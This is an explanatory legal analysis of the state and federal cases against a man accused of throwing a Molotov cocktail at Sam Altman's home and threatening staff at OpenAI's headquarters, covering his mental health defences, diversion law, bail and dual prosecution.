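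The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2025) started at offense level 24, added 12 levels for terrorism and subtracted 3 for the guilty plea. Level 33 in criminal history category VI gives a range of 235 to 293 months, but the statutory maximum lowered the top to 240. The U.S. Attorney's Office asked for 188 months, 47 below the bottom of the range. Prosecutors argued that Goonan was dangerous and felt no remorse, and cited letters from jail that praised the attacks and encouraged more. In the *Government's Response to Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* (2025), they said the 47-month reduction was more than enough to account for Goonan's "past struggles".

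Judge Jeffrey White gave no reduction and sentenced Goonan to 235 months in prison, more than 19 years, followed by 15 years of supervision. He also ordered Goonan to pay $94,267.51 in restitution. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Domestic Terrorist Sentenced To More Than 19 Years In Prison* that White called Goonan a "domestic terrorist" and found that the crime involved or was meant to promote a federal crime of terrorism. The office did not explain why White went beyond the prosecutors' request.

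Other judges have gone far below the recommended range. Sophie Roske, who pleaded guilty to attempting to assassinate Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh, received eight years. The Justice Department has appealed, arguing that the judge misapplied the terrorism adjustment and gave too much weight to Roske's personal characteristics, including a history of mental illness, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Seeks to Overturn Sentence of Would-Be Kavanaugh Assassin* (2026). Kavanaugh is a government official, so linking the crime to government was much easier than it would be for the attack on Altman's home.

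Moreno-Gama's alleged conduct resembles Goonan's. Both cases involve Molotov cocktails, an attempt to break into a building through glass, and a written call for others to act. Goonan caused more damage over a longer period, but Moreno-Gama allegedly went to a home to kill someone, which a judge could consider worse.

But Goonan attacked a police car and a federal building, and admitted in a signed confession that he wanted to coerce governments. Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked a businessman's home and a private company, and has not publicly admitted such an aim. Unless he conceded it in a plea agreement, Missakian's office would have to prove it.

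## Mental illness and its possible effect on the case

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was psychotic on the night of the attack. His mental health could delay a trial, weaken the charges that require intent to kill, or send him to a hospital instead of prison. In state court it could also lead to mental health diversion, in which a judge suspends the prosecution for treatment and dismisses the charges if the treatment goes well. Diversion would help him most, but it would not end the federal case, and in July his lawyer said the defense was not pursuing it for now.

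### What his lawyers and parents have said

Almost everything public about Moreno-Gama's mental health comes from his lawyers and parents. No doctor appears to have testified in open court. His lawyers have mentioned autism and psychosis but have not said publicly which other disorders doctors diagnosed.

After Moreno-Gama's first court appearance on 14 April, his lawyer, Ward, told reporters that Moreno-Gama had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in "an acute mental health crisis", Bloomberg Government reported. His parents said in a statement that he had "been suffering recently from a mental illness crisis" and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. On 5 May Ward asked for a mental health evaluation. According to the Associated Press, the judge agreed and scheduled a hearing later that month to discuss the results. The results do not seem to be public.

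At the bail hearing on 12 May, Ward said Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis, Courthouse News reported. If medical records confirm the February date, he was in treatment about two months before the attack, and his lawyers did not invent the illness afterwards. The date also makes his interview with Mills in late January, when he seemed cogent, weak evidence of his condition in April.

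On 8 July Moreno-Gama's lawyer said he had been suffering from "acute psychosis" at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to Rodríguez. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, for example through hallucinations or delusions (fixed false beliefs). His lawyers have not said publicly what symptoms he had on 10 April, how they led to the attack, or how autism is relevant. Autism is a developmental condition and does not itself involve psychosis.

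### The prosecution's response

District Attorney Jenkins said there was no evidence that Moreno-Gama had mental health issues. She described him as someone who "understood what he believed his mission to be" and tried diligently to carry it out. Courthouse News published the remark in its report on the federal hearing of 1 May, before Ward told the court about the psychiatrist, so Jenkins may have known less then than she does now. A sense of mission does not rule out psychosis, because it can come from a delusion.

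Trevisan complained at the bail hearing that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. She called this misleading and said the defence had refused her office's requests for more. Ward replied that prosecutors had received what the defence intended to use and were "not entitled" to anything else until 30 days before trial.

California law supports Ward on the general deadline for sharing trial evidence. But withholding most of the report prevents prosecutors from testing the claims in the withheld part and gives a judge less reason to rely on them. Judge Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but still kept him in jail.

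### Four ways illness could affect the case

| Legal route | What the court asks | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence to stand trial | Can he understand the case and help his lawyers now? | The case stops while he receives treatment |
| Disputed intent | Did he actually intend to kill? | Acquittal on the three charges that require that intent |
| Insanity | Did illness stop him from understanding his act, or that it was wrong? | Commitment for treatment, usually in a hospital, instead of prison |
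| Mental health diversion | Did a disorder play a significant part, and would treatment in the community be safe? | Up to two years of treatment, then dismissal of the state charges |

Federal courts also deal with competence, intent and insanity, under slightly different rules. California's diversion law applies only in state court.

### Competence to stand trial

The US Constitution forbids trying a defendant who is not mentally competent. In California, a defendant is incompetent if a mental disorder or developmental disability prevents him from understanding the proceedings or rationally helping his lawyer, according to a bill analysis from the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2026). The federal test is very similar. Both tests concern the defendant's current condition, so a man who was psychotic in April could be competent by July.

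A judge who finds a defendant incompetent suspends the case and usually sends him to a state hospital or another treatment programme. The prosecution resumes if he recovers. California generally allows up to two years of this treatment in a felony case. If treatment fails, the state can seek a conservatorship, a court order that puts someone else in charge of his care.

No report says that a judge has found Moreno-Gama incompetent to stand trial, or whether the evaluation in May addressed his competence. The state judge set a July date for his preliminary hearing, which normally could not go ahead if the case were suspended over his competence. On 1 May, Moreno-Gama told a federal magistrate judge that he understood the charges. A short answer in court is weak evidence of competence, but his lawyers would be expected to tell the court if they doubted it.

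### Using illness to dispute intent

California once let defendants argue that mental illness left them unable to form the intent a crime required. The Legislature abolished this "diminished capacity" defence in 1981, two years after a San Francisco jury convicted Dan White of manslaughter instead of murder for killing Mayor George Moscone and Supervisor Harvey Milk.

The defence can still offer evidence of a disorder to show that Moreno-Gama did not actually intend to kill or did not premeditate. A psychiatrist may describe the illness and its symptoms but may not tell the jury whether Moreno-Gama had the required intent. Even if the argument succeeded completely, he would still face the other eight state charges.

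Ward's claim that Moreno-Gama acted from a crisis "and not any desire to harm" points towards an argument that he lacked the intent to kill. But a delusion often gives someone a reason to kill without removing the intent. A man who attacks someone he falsely believes is about to destroy the world still means to kill him. The phrase "killed /attempted to kill" in the document makes it especially hard to argue that Moreno-Gama had another aim.

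Moreno-Gama's lawyers may have a better chance of disputing premeditation, by arguing that disordered thinking kept him from weighing the decision. If they succeeded, the possible sentence would be lower for attempted murder, but not for the device charge that also requires intent to kill.

In *People v. Elmore* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant cannot reduce murder to manslaughter by claiming self-defence based purely on a delusion, and must instead raise the delusion through an insanity plea. The same reasoning would probably apply if Moreno-Gama claimed that he was defending humanity.

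Disputing intent to kill would not help Moreno-Gama much in the federal case, because neither charge requires it. His lawyers would have to show that he did not mean to damage property by fire, or did not know what he was carrying.

### The insanity defence

A California defendant is legally insane if, because of a mental disease or defect, he could not understand the nature of his act or could not tell right from wrong when he committed it. The defendant has to plead insanity specifically, and no report says Moreno-Gama has done so. If he pleads both not guilty and insanity, the jury first decides whether he committed the crimes. It considers his sanity only if it convicts him, and he then has to prove that he was more likely than not insane.

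Federal law is stricter than state law. It requires the defendant to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that a "severe" mental disease or defect left him unable to appreciate the nature or wrongfulness of his act. A state jury and a federal jury could therefore reach different verdicts about the same conduct.

The alleged contents of the document suggest that Moreno-Gama understood he was trying to kill someone, so any argument about his sanity would probably be about whether he knew it was wrong. He allegedly wrote about advocating for others to "commit crimes", which suggests he knew such acts were illegal, but in California that knowledge alone does not prove a defendant was sane. In *People v. Stress* (1988), a man had killed his wife to get a public hearing for a conspiracy he imagined. An appeals court ordered a new decision on his sanity because the trial judge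 had considered only whether he knew the killing was against the law.

Moral wrongness, however, means wrongness by society's standards. A defendant who knows that other people would condemn a killing, but thinks they are mistaken, is sane under this test. Moreno-Gama's writing could weaken an insanity defense, because an author who tries to persuade readers that violence is justified seems to know that most of them disagree.

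Experts would also have to distinguish symptoms of illness from opinions. Many people who are not ill believe that AI could cause human extinction, so that belief alone would not show a delusion. The defence would need further evidence, such as that Moreno-Gama believed he had received a personal command. His lawyers have not publicly described any such symptom, and the document's reference to "a sign from the divine" is too brief to establish one.

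California courts usually send defendants found not guilty by reason of insanity to a state hospital. They can be held there for as long as the maximum sentence for the crime, which could be life in this case. Moreno-Gama could apply for release after 180 days, but a court would have to find that his illness no longer made him dangerous. A federal court would also commit him after such a verdict, and he would have to prove that releasing him was safe.

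### Whether weeks of planning rule out psychosis

Evidence of planning does not automatically defeat an insanity defence under state or federal law. John Hinckley followed President Jimmy Carter in 1980, bought guns, and wrote a letter about his plan before he shot President Ronald Reagan in March 1981. A jury in Washington found him not guilty by reason of insanity the next year. At the time, the government had to prove sanity beyond reasonable doubt. Congress adopted a stricter federal test in 1984 because of the verdict, and the same evidence might not lead to an acquittal today.

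Evidence of planning makes intent to kill and premeditation easier to prove. For an insanity defence, the details of the planning matter more than how long it took. Hiding a plan suggests that a person knows others would think it wrong, while a plan that makes sense only within a delusion supports the defence. Moreno-Gama allegedly ran from Altman's house and then announced his intentions in front of guards and cameras, which could support either side.

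If Trevisan is right that Moreno-Gama planned the attack for weeks, Moreno-Gama was probably seeing the psychiatrist for at least some of that time. Records of those appointments could be the best evidence of what he believed before he had criminal charges to defend against.

### Who can get mental health diversion

California created mental health diversion in 2018 because lawmakers thought jail made many people's illnesses worse and did little to prevent further crime. Under the rules in force in December 2026, a defendant has to meet two conditions to be eligible, the California Senate Committee on Public Safety explains:

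- He has a disorder in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard American psychiatric handbook, and an expert has diagnosed or treated it within the past five years. The law excludes antisocial personality disorder and pedophilia.
- The disorder was a significant factor in the alleged crime. The judge must presume that it was, unless clear and convincing evidence shows that it did not motivate, cause or contribute to the defendant's involvement.

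The presumption makes diversion much easier to obtain than an insanity verdict. Moreno-Gama would not have to prove that illness stopped him from knowing right from wrong, and prosecutors would have to show that it did not even contribute to the alleged crimes. The court heard in July that he had a "qualifying" diagnosis, which met only the first condition for diversion.

The judge must then decide whether he is suitable for diversion. An expert has to say that his symptoms would respond to treatment. He must agree to the treatment and give up his right to a speedy trial, although a judge can divert an incompetent defendant who cannot consent. Treating him outside custody must not create an "unreasonable risk of danger to public safety".

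Under that danger test, the court considers only whether he is likely to commit a "super strike", a category of very serious crimes that includes murder, attempted murder and serious felonies punishable by life in prison. In *People v. Whitmill* (2022), an appeals court reversed a denial of diversion because the evidence did not show such a risk. In *People v. Pacheco* (2022), another court upheld a denial for a man with schizophrenia who had started a brush fire. A psychologist thought he would probably become psychotic and reoffend if he used methamphetamine again, and the evidence suggested he would use it again.

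The law bars diversion for murder, voluntary manslaughter, rape and most other sex offences, and certain crimes involving weapons of mass destruction. None of the eleven state charges against Moreno-Gama is for any of these crimes. Attempted murder is eligible even though it is a super strike, because the danger test concerns what a defendant might do during treatment.

The main dispute would probably be over that test. Prosecutors could point to the document's alleged call for killings and to the devices Moreno-Gama still had when police arrested him. His lawyers could cite his clean record, current treatment, and support from his church and his mother, who Ward says has moved to be near him. Judge Wine's finding in May that Moreno-Gama was dangerous would help prosecutors, but Wine was deciding on bail, not on a supervised treatment plan.

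Even if Moreno-Gama met every requirement for diversion, the judge could refuse it for reasons consistent with the law's aim of treating people. Supporters of changing the law said it sometimes forced judges to grant diversion against their judgment. The California Public Defenders Association replied that the law never required judges to grant it. The case law is closer to the association's view, although under *Whitmill* a judge cannot refuse diversion because of a general fear of danger.

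Diversion for a felony can last up to two years, with treatment in a hospital or the community. The treatment provider reports regularly to the court and both sides, and the judge can restart the prosecution if the defendant does badly or faces a new felony charge. If he does well, the judge must dismiss the charges. The law then treats the arrest as if it never happened, with exceptions such as applications to become a police officer.

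### The stricter law from January 2027

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill on 29 June 2026 that makes it easier for judges to refuse diversion. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 46* (2026) replaces the super-strike test with a broader test of whether the defendant would pose "a substantial and undue risk to the physical safety of another person". A judge could therefore refuse diversion because of a serious risk of injury, without finding that the defendant was likely to try to kill anyone. The judge must also consider the victim's rights and explain any refusal aloud.

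The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Misdemeanor DUI needs a mental health diversion exception* (Brand, 2026). *Governor Newsom signs bipartisan measure giving judges stronger tools* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) says the law removes a "narrow legal standard" that restricted judges. In the Santa Maria Sun's *A courthouse divided*, Erica Sutherland, a public defender in Santa Barbara County, called the new wording "super vague" and expected prosecutors to use it in every case.

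The amendment also limits the presumption that illness contributed to the crime, which will apply only if the defendant was diagnosed "within five years of the current offense". The Legislature's summary describes this as the five years before the offense. Ward has not said when Moreno-Gama received each diagnosis. If the relevant one came only after his arrest, prosecutors could argue that the presumption does not apply.

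It is unclear whether the new rules would apply to him if he sought diversion in 2027, because the bill does not say how to treat crimes committed earlier. His lawyers could argue that applying a harsher rule to an alleged crime from April 2026 would be unconstitutional, and prosecutors could answer that diversion is a matter of procedure.

### The Dharmesh Patel case

The case of Dharmesh Patel, a radiologist from Pasadena, shows that diversion can end a prosecution for attempted murder. On 2 January 2023 Patel drove his Tesla, with his wife and two children inside, off a cliff about 250 feet high on the coast south of San Francisco. All four survived, but his wife and children were injured. San Mateo County prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

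Patel told a psychiatrist that he was depressed and had delusions that kidnappers would traffic his children, the Associated Press reported. He was diagnosed with major depression with psychotic features, according to District Attorney Steve Wagstaffe in the San Mateo Daily Journal. In 2024, Judge Susan Jakubowski granted him diversion over prosecutors' objections, through a two-year programme run by Stanford University's forensic psychiatrists, according to AuntMinnie's *Calif. radiologist heads for mental health diversion program rather than trial*.

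Patel left jail to live with his parents. He wore a GPS bracelet, gave up his passport and driving licence, and checked in with the court every week. On 6 July 2026, two days before Moreno-Gama's hearing, another judge dismissed all the charges. Wagstaffe said the judge "was required by the law" to do so because Patel had completed the programme. If anyone in the car had died, Patel would have faced a murder charge and been ineligible for diversion.

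The Patel case helps Moreno-Gama in one respect, because a judge decided that treatment could keep the public safe even though Patel allegedly intended to kill and caused serious harm. But the two men would present different risks. Patel's delusions concerned his own family, and his wife testified that she forgave him and wanted him home, which Wagstaffe thought influenced the ruling. Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked a stranger over the stranger's work and carried the names of other people. Neither Altman nor the guard has publicly supported diversion.

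Patel also had no federal charges pending. Rockie Daren Ginter's case may be closer to Moreno-Gama's in the type of crime. A Santa Barbara County judge granted Ginter diversion after his arrest for alleged arson in 2024. Ginter entered an 18-month residential programme with court hearings every other month, the Santa Maria Sun reported. Prosecutors had objected that he might start a worse fire that hurt or killed someone.

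### Why his lawyers may have set diversion aside

SFist reported in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion in the state case. On 8 July, after the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis, Ward told reporters that the defense was not pursuing diversion at this time. The defense could still seek it later, since the law allows diversion at any point before the case is decided. In the remarks Rodríguez reported, Ward gave no reason for the change.

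The new law probably does not explain why the defence is waiting to request diversion. Newsom had signed it nine days earlier, but its stricter test starts in January, which would be a reason to apply sooner. The defence may instead want to hold the preliminary hearing first, since Ward hopes it will bring out a fuller story. If a judge dismissed the attempted murder charges at that hearing, Moreno-Gama would look less dangerous in a later request for diversion.

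Applying for diversion would also require the defence to produce medical evidence that it has so far mostly kept from prosecutors. California restricts the use of diversion records in other proceedings but makes an exception for some relevant evidence, and federal courts follow their own evidence rules. His lawyers may worry that statements he made to a doctor would help prosecutors in both cases.

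The federal case is probably the biggest practical obstacle to diversion. If Moreno-Gama completed diversion, the state judge would have to dismiss the charges in the diverted case, but Missakian's office could continue its own case because the federal and state governments can prosecute the same conduct separately. A federal judge has also ordered him detained, and he could not begin treatment in the community while that order kept him in custody.

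Federal prosecutors can agree to divert a defendant from prosecution, but they rarely have reason to do so in a case they describe as possible terrorism. If Moreno-Gama were convicted of the federal property charge, mental illness could lead a judge to give him a shorter sentence, but normally not one below the five-year minimum.

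## Hearings, detention and the order of the two prosecutions

Moreno-Gama went to jail on the morning of the attack, and state and federal judges have since ordered his detention. The last reported step in the federal case was on 1 May. The last in the state case was on 8 July, when a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August. Neither case was close to trial on those dates.

If a federal court convicted or acquitted Moreno-Gama before the state case ended, California law might prevent the state from trying him for attempted murder. A state verdict would not stop the federal prosecution.

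### The record of both cases

| Date (2026) | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | State | District Attorney Jenkins announces eleven charges |
| 13 April | Federal | Villalobos swears to the complaint |
| 14 April | State | First appearance; Judge Wine orders no bail and delays the arraignment |
| 1 May | Federal | First appearance, before Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson |
| 5 May | State | Not guilty pleas |
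| 12 May | State | Judge Wine refuses bail |
| 12 May | Federal | Date set for a preliminary hearing; outcome unreported |
| 15 May | State | First date set for a preliminary hearing |
| 8 July | State | A judge sets the preliminary hearing for 19 August |
| 19 August | State | Date set for the preliminary hearing; outcome unreported |

Villalobos swore to the federal complaint by telephone and asked for an arrest warrant, but Moreno-Gama did not appear in federal court for another 18 days. He was already in jail on the state charges, so federal prosecutors had little reason to hurry.

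At the first state hearing, on 14 April, Moreno-Gama kept his eyes down and softly answered "yes" when Wine asked whether he agreed to a delay, according to the Associated Press. The District Attorney's office had asked that he be held without bail because of the risk to public safety, Gold reported, and Wine agreed. Moreno-Gama did not speak at his arraignment on 5 May, when his lawyer entered his pleas, according to Newsday.

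Courthouse News gave only the day of the week for the first federal appearance and the bail hearing. The first appearance was on a Friday before the arraignment of 5 May, almost certainly 1 May, because Hixson set a preliminary hearing for 12 May and federal rules require one within 14 days of the first appearance if the defendant is in custody. The bail hearing was on 12 May, the only Tuesday between the pleas of 5 May and the hearing planned for 15 May.

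In California, a defendant in custody has a right to a preliminary hearing within ten court days of his plea, and within 60 calendar days unless he personally agrees to wait longer. The original hearing date, 15 May, met the first limit. By 8 July both limits had passed, and Rodríguez reported for ABC7 San Francisco that Moreno-Gama had requested a "voluntary extension", so the delay to August was his side's choice.

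No news outlet appears to have reported whether the hearing on 19 August took place. Reporters had covered most of the earlier state hearings and would probably have noticed if a judge had sent an attempted murder charge to trial or dismissed it, so the lack of coverage is weak evidence that the hearing was postponed again. The federal case is even harder to follow because no report describes the hearing planned for 12 May.

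The preliminary hearing would be the first real test of the state's evidence. California allows experienced police officers to repeat there what witnesses told them, so an officer could describe the alleged threats at OpenAI in place of the guards. If the judge sent the case to trial, prosecutors would file a new charging document and Moreno-Gama would enter a plea to it.

### The bail hearing

On 12 May Ward asked Wine to release Moreno-Gama on his own recognizance, meaning a promise to return to court, or to set bail at $10,000. A defendant's family usually pays a bail agent about a tenth of the total, so bail at that level might have cost his parents about $1,000. Ward said Moreno-Gama was neither a danger to the community nor likely to flee. She said he had "ample support" from his church in Texas and from local churches, Courthouse News reported.

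Abusamra accepted that the charges were serious but repeated the defence's complaint about Altman's wealth, asking Wine to treat the case "like any other case". The request was fair, but it did not address how dangerous Moreno-Gama would be if released, which Wine had to decide. To show unequal treatment, the defence would have needed examples of similar defendants whom San Francisco judges had released, and Courthouse News did not report that the defence offered any.

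Trevisan, for the prosecution, rejected the suggestion of favouritism and asked Wine to refuse bail. She called Moreno-Gama "extraordinarily dangerous" and said support from his family and community had not stopped him in April. The point about support was probably her best argument on bail. By Ward's account, Moreno-Gama had also been seeing a psychiatrist since February, so the defence was offering much the same safeguards that had already failed. Ward could answer that Moreno-Gama's mother had since moved to be near him and that a court could supervise him much more closely than his family had.

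Wine found clear and convincing evidence that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public, citing the violence towards Altman and the long preparation. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, but said that "here at the bail hearing, I have to protect the public".

### When a California judge can refuse bail

California's constitution gives most defendants a right to bail. Article I, section 12 makes an exception for some violent felonies when the evidence of guilt is strong and the judge finds, by clear and convincing evidence, a "substantial likelihood" that releasing the defendant would result in great bodily harm to others. A separate exception covers felony defendants who have threatened someone with great bodily harm and would probably carry out the threat.

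The California Supreme Court held in *In re White* (2020) that the first condition requires enough solid evidence to support a guilty verdict, but the judge does not decide whether the defendant is guilty. The second condition is harder to meet because it requires clear and convincing evidence, which must show that the danger is highly probable. That standard is still lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

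The court also held, in *In re Humphrey* (2021), that a judge setting bail must consider what the defendant can afford. Before ordering detention, the judge must find that no milder condition, such as electronic monitoring or supervised treatment, would protect the public and ensure that the defendant returns to court. Kenneth Humphrey, a retired San Francisco man accused of robbing a neighbour of a few dollars and a bottle of cologne, had stayed in jail because he could not pay bail of $350,000.

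The alleged attack, the threats at OpenAI and the document's call for more killings support Wine's finding that Moreno-Gama was dangerous. His clean record and treatment were evidence against it, but a judge could reasonably doubt that an ankle monitor would stop someone who had made no serious attempt to avoid arrest.

The defence still had two possible objections. The first was that the constitution refers to felonies involving violence "on another person", and the device burned only a gate. But courts would probably accept an attempt to kill people in a house as violence against them, and the alleged threats at OpenAI might support detention separately. The second was that Wine did not discuss any alternative to jail in the remarks Courthouse News reported, though he may have done so at another point in the hearing.

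If a judge dismissed the attempted murder charges at the preliminary hearing, the defence would have a strong reason to ask for bail again.

### Why the federal defender did not seek release

Moreno-Gama would probably have stayed in custody even if Wine had granted bail. Eleven days earlier, federal prosecutors had asked Hixson to detain him as a danger to the community and a flight risk, and Hixson had placed him in the custody of the U.S. Marshals Service.

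His federal public defender, Jodi Linker, told Hixson that she would normally ask for a client's release but was not asking then because Moreno-Gama was already in detention, Courthouse News reported. She reserved the right to ask later. A federal release order on 1 May would not have freed him, because the state was holding him without bail. A contested hearing could also have produced an unfavourable ruling for her to overcome later.

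Federal law gave her another reason to wait. Judges must normally release a defendant unless no conditions would reasonably protect the public and ensure that he returns to court, but for certain crimes they start by presuming that no conditions would be enough. The presumption applies to the property charge, even if prosecutors never allege a terrorist motive, because Congress listed section 844(i) among terrorism-related offences. Linker would have had to produce some evidence that release was safe, and a psychiatric report or treatment plan might not have been ready three weeks after the arrest.

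When two governments prosecute the same defendant, the one that arrested him first usually keeps the primary right to hold him and lends him to the other for hearings. San Francisco police arrested Moreno-Gama, so California probably has that right despite Hixson's order. That would explain why he was back in state court four days later.

### Why both governments can prosecute him

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars putting anyone in jeopardy twice "for the same offence". The Supreme Court has long held that this does not stop a state and the federal government from each prosecuting the same conduct. It reaffirmed the rule by seven votes to two in *Gamble v. United States* (2019).

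In 2015, police in Mobile, Alabama, found a handgun in Terance Gamble's car. Gamble had a robbery conviction, so possessing the gun broke both state and federal law. He pleaded guilty in state court, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun. The federal case added almost three years to his time in prison.

Justice Alito's majority opinion depended on the meaning of the word "offence". Alito reasoned that an offence is a violation of a law and that a law belongs to the government that made it, so one act that breaks the laws of two governments is two offences. He also relied on about 170 years of precedent and on the different interests that two governments may have in the same act.

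Justices Ginsburg and Gorsuch dissented separately. Ginsburg argued that the federal and state governments both draw their power from the same people, so treating one offence as two defeats the purpose of protecting defendants from repeated trials. Gorsuch thought the rule let governments keep trying a person until they liked the result. Their objections have some force when the two governments work closely together, as they have here. The U.S. Attorney's Office credited its case to a joint investigation by the FBI and San Francisco police.

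An earlier ruling, *Bartkus v. Illinois* (1959), left room for a challenge if one government's prosecution is only a cover for the other's. Courts almost never find that this has happened, and sharing evidence is not enough to prove it. In San Francisco each office has its own charges and its own reasons for bringing them, so a constitutional challenge would almost certainly fail.

### California's limit on a second trial

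California gives defendants more protection against a second prosecution than the US Constitution requires. Under Penal Code section 656, a defendant has a complete defence if a federal court, or a court in another state, has already convicted or acquitted him in a prosecution based on the same "act or omission".

A federal conviction or acquittal can block a state trial, but California cannot pass a law that blocks a federal trial. The state can continue its case while federal charges are pending.

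To decide whether two prosecutions concern the same act, the California Supreme Court compares what the defendant physically did, not the names of the crimes. In *People v. Comingore* (1977), it held that California could not try a man for stealing a car after Oregon had convicted him of using it without permission. Theft also required intent to keep the car permanently, but the physical act was the same. Under *People v. Belcher* (1974), a state charge can still proceed if it requires a further physical act. For example, a verdict on an assault need not prevent a trial for robbery, because robbery also involves taking something.

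This test puts the attempted murder charges at risk. Trying to murder Altman differs from trying to burn his property mainly in the intent to kill, and under *Comingore* a difference in intent does not justify a second trial.

### The DePape case

The same rule disrupted the prosecution of David DePape, who broke into Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco home in October 2022, when she was Speaker of the House of Representatives. She was away, and he hit her husband, Paul, with a hammer. As in Moreno-Gama's case, state and federal prosecutors both filed charges within days.

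At DePape's preliminary hearing in the state case that December, prosecutors presented emergency call audio, police video and testimony from investigators. Judge Stephen Murphy sent every state charge to trial, including attempted murder, according to CBS News' *David DePape ordered to stand trial in violent assault of Paul Pelosi*. The federal case went to trial first, and in November 2023 a jury convicted DePape of attempting to kidnap a federal official and assaulting a member of an official's family. A judge later sentenced him to 30 years.

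In June 2024, during DePape's state trial, Judge Harry Dorfman dismissed the charges of attempted murder, assault with a deadly weapon and elder abuse. KQED reported that he did so because the federal jury had already convicted DePape for those acts, and the evidence showed the "same place, same time, same act". Both sides asked the California Court of Appeal to review the ruling, which put the trial on hold.

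The attempted murder charge against DePape was dismissed even though it required proof that he meant to kill, which the federal assault charge did not. The dismissal came 18 months after a judge had found enough evidence for a trial, so a successful preliminary hearing would not protect the charges against Moreno-Gama from a similar dismissal.

DePape gained little, because the trial continued on charges involving other acts and the jury convicted him of crimes including burglary and aggravated kidnapping. Dorfman sentenced him to life without parole. Prosecutors in Moreno-Gama's case have no comparable charge based on a separate act, because all three charges that could bring a life sentence depend on the throw at the house.

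Jenkins was District Attorney during the DePape case. The public defender's office that represents Moreno-Gama defended DePape against her office, and Linker defended DePape in federal court.

### Which charges rest on the same act

The state charges cover five things that Moreno-Gama allegedly did. The last column applies if a federal court reaches a verdict on the matching count before the state trial.

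| Alleged act | State charges | Matching federal count | Could the state still try him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a lit device at Altman's property | Two of attempted murder, igniting a device with intent to murder, arson of the gate, attempted arson | Attempted destruction of property, if it covers the house | Probably not |
| Trying to burn the headquarters | Attempted arson of an occupied building | Attempted destruction of property | Probably not |
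| Having incendiary devices | Three possession charges at the house | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Probably not for the same device |
| Bringing kerosene to the headquarters | Possessing a flammable substance | None directly | Probably |
| Threatening people at the headquarters | Attempted criminal threats | None | Yes |

Most of the possible prison time is in the first row, so the main question is which property the first federal count covers. Villalobos describes both the throw and the attempt on the headquarters but alleges only one violation of section 844(i). Under *Jones*, that section probably does not cover Altman's home.

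The weakness in the federal case therefore helps the state case. If federal prosecutors limited the first count to OpenAI's headquarters, a conviction would block the state's charge of attempted arson at the headquarters, which carries at most three years. The throw at Altman's home happened more than an hour earlier in another part of the city, so a judge could hardly apply Dorfman's description of one place, one time and one act to both events.

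If a federal conviction covered the attack on the house, it could end the state's attempted murder case. The second attempted murder count might be slightly more likely to survive because it concerns a security guard, and prosecutors could argue that each victim justifies a separate trial. But Moreno-Gama allegedly threw only one device, and the test in *Comingore* depends on the act.

A federal acquittal could be just as damaging to the state's case as a conviction, because Section 656 covers both. If a federal jury acquitted Moreno-Gama over the house only because it was not commercial property, his lawyers could argue that California could no longer try him for the throw. The U.S. Attorney's Office has good reason to settle the point in the indictment, before any trial begins.

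The unregistered firearm count is a smaller threat to the state's case. Throwing a Molotov cocktail requires a physical act beyond possessing it, so a conviction on that count should not bar the attempted murder charges, though it could bar some of the state's possession charges.

### What depends on which case finishes first

Moreno-Gama's lawyers could try to use the rule by having him plead guilty in federal court first, since a guilty plea counts as a conviction. If the plea covered the throw, he could face a federal maximum of 20 years on the property count instead of a possible life sentence.

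That plan faces a serious obstacle because a federal judge cannot enter judgment on a guilty plea without facts that support every element of the crime, including the link to commerce. The defence would have to argue that Altman's home was commercial property, while prosecutors, if they wanted to protect the state case, would argue that it was not. A plea based only on the headquarters would be much easier to obtain but would have little effect on the attempted murder charges.

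The exchange might not favour him. The federal system has no parole, and a finding that he wanted to coerce the government could lead to a sentence of close to 20 years. The kind of California life sentence he faces allows a first parole hearing much earlier, but the parole board could deny him parole indefinitely.

If the state case finished first, *Gamble* would allow the federal case to continue whatever the result. The main restraint would be the Justice Department's Petite policy, which requires federal prosecutors to get a senior official's approval after a state verdict on substantially the same acts. The official must decide that the state case left an important federal interest "demonstrably unvindicated". Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court.

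An acquittal on attempted murder would make a continued federal prosecution more likely, since neither federal charge requires an intent to kill. A life sentence in the state case would make the federal prosecution less necessary, but might not end it. Mohamed Soliman was already serving life on Colorado charges for firebombing demonstrators in Boulder when he pleaded guilty on 29 October 2026 to federal hate crimes over the same attack, Urriste reported in *El autor del ataque con Molotov contra judíos en Boulder*. In Moreno-Gama's case, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche promised in April that the government would prosecute the alleged acts "aggressively", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

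If Moreno-Gama is convicted in both courts, he could serve the sentences together or one after the other. A federal sentence imposed at a different time from another sentence generally runs consecutively unless a judge orders otherwise, and he could not count the same months in jail towards both. Lawyers often avoid these problems by negotiating both cases at once. A joint agreement could set the facts he admits in each court, the order of the pleas and the total time in prison. Neither side has said publicly that such talks are under way.
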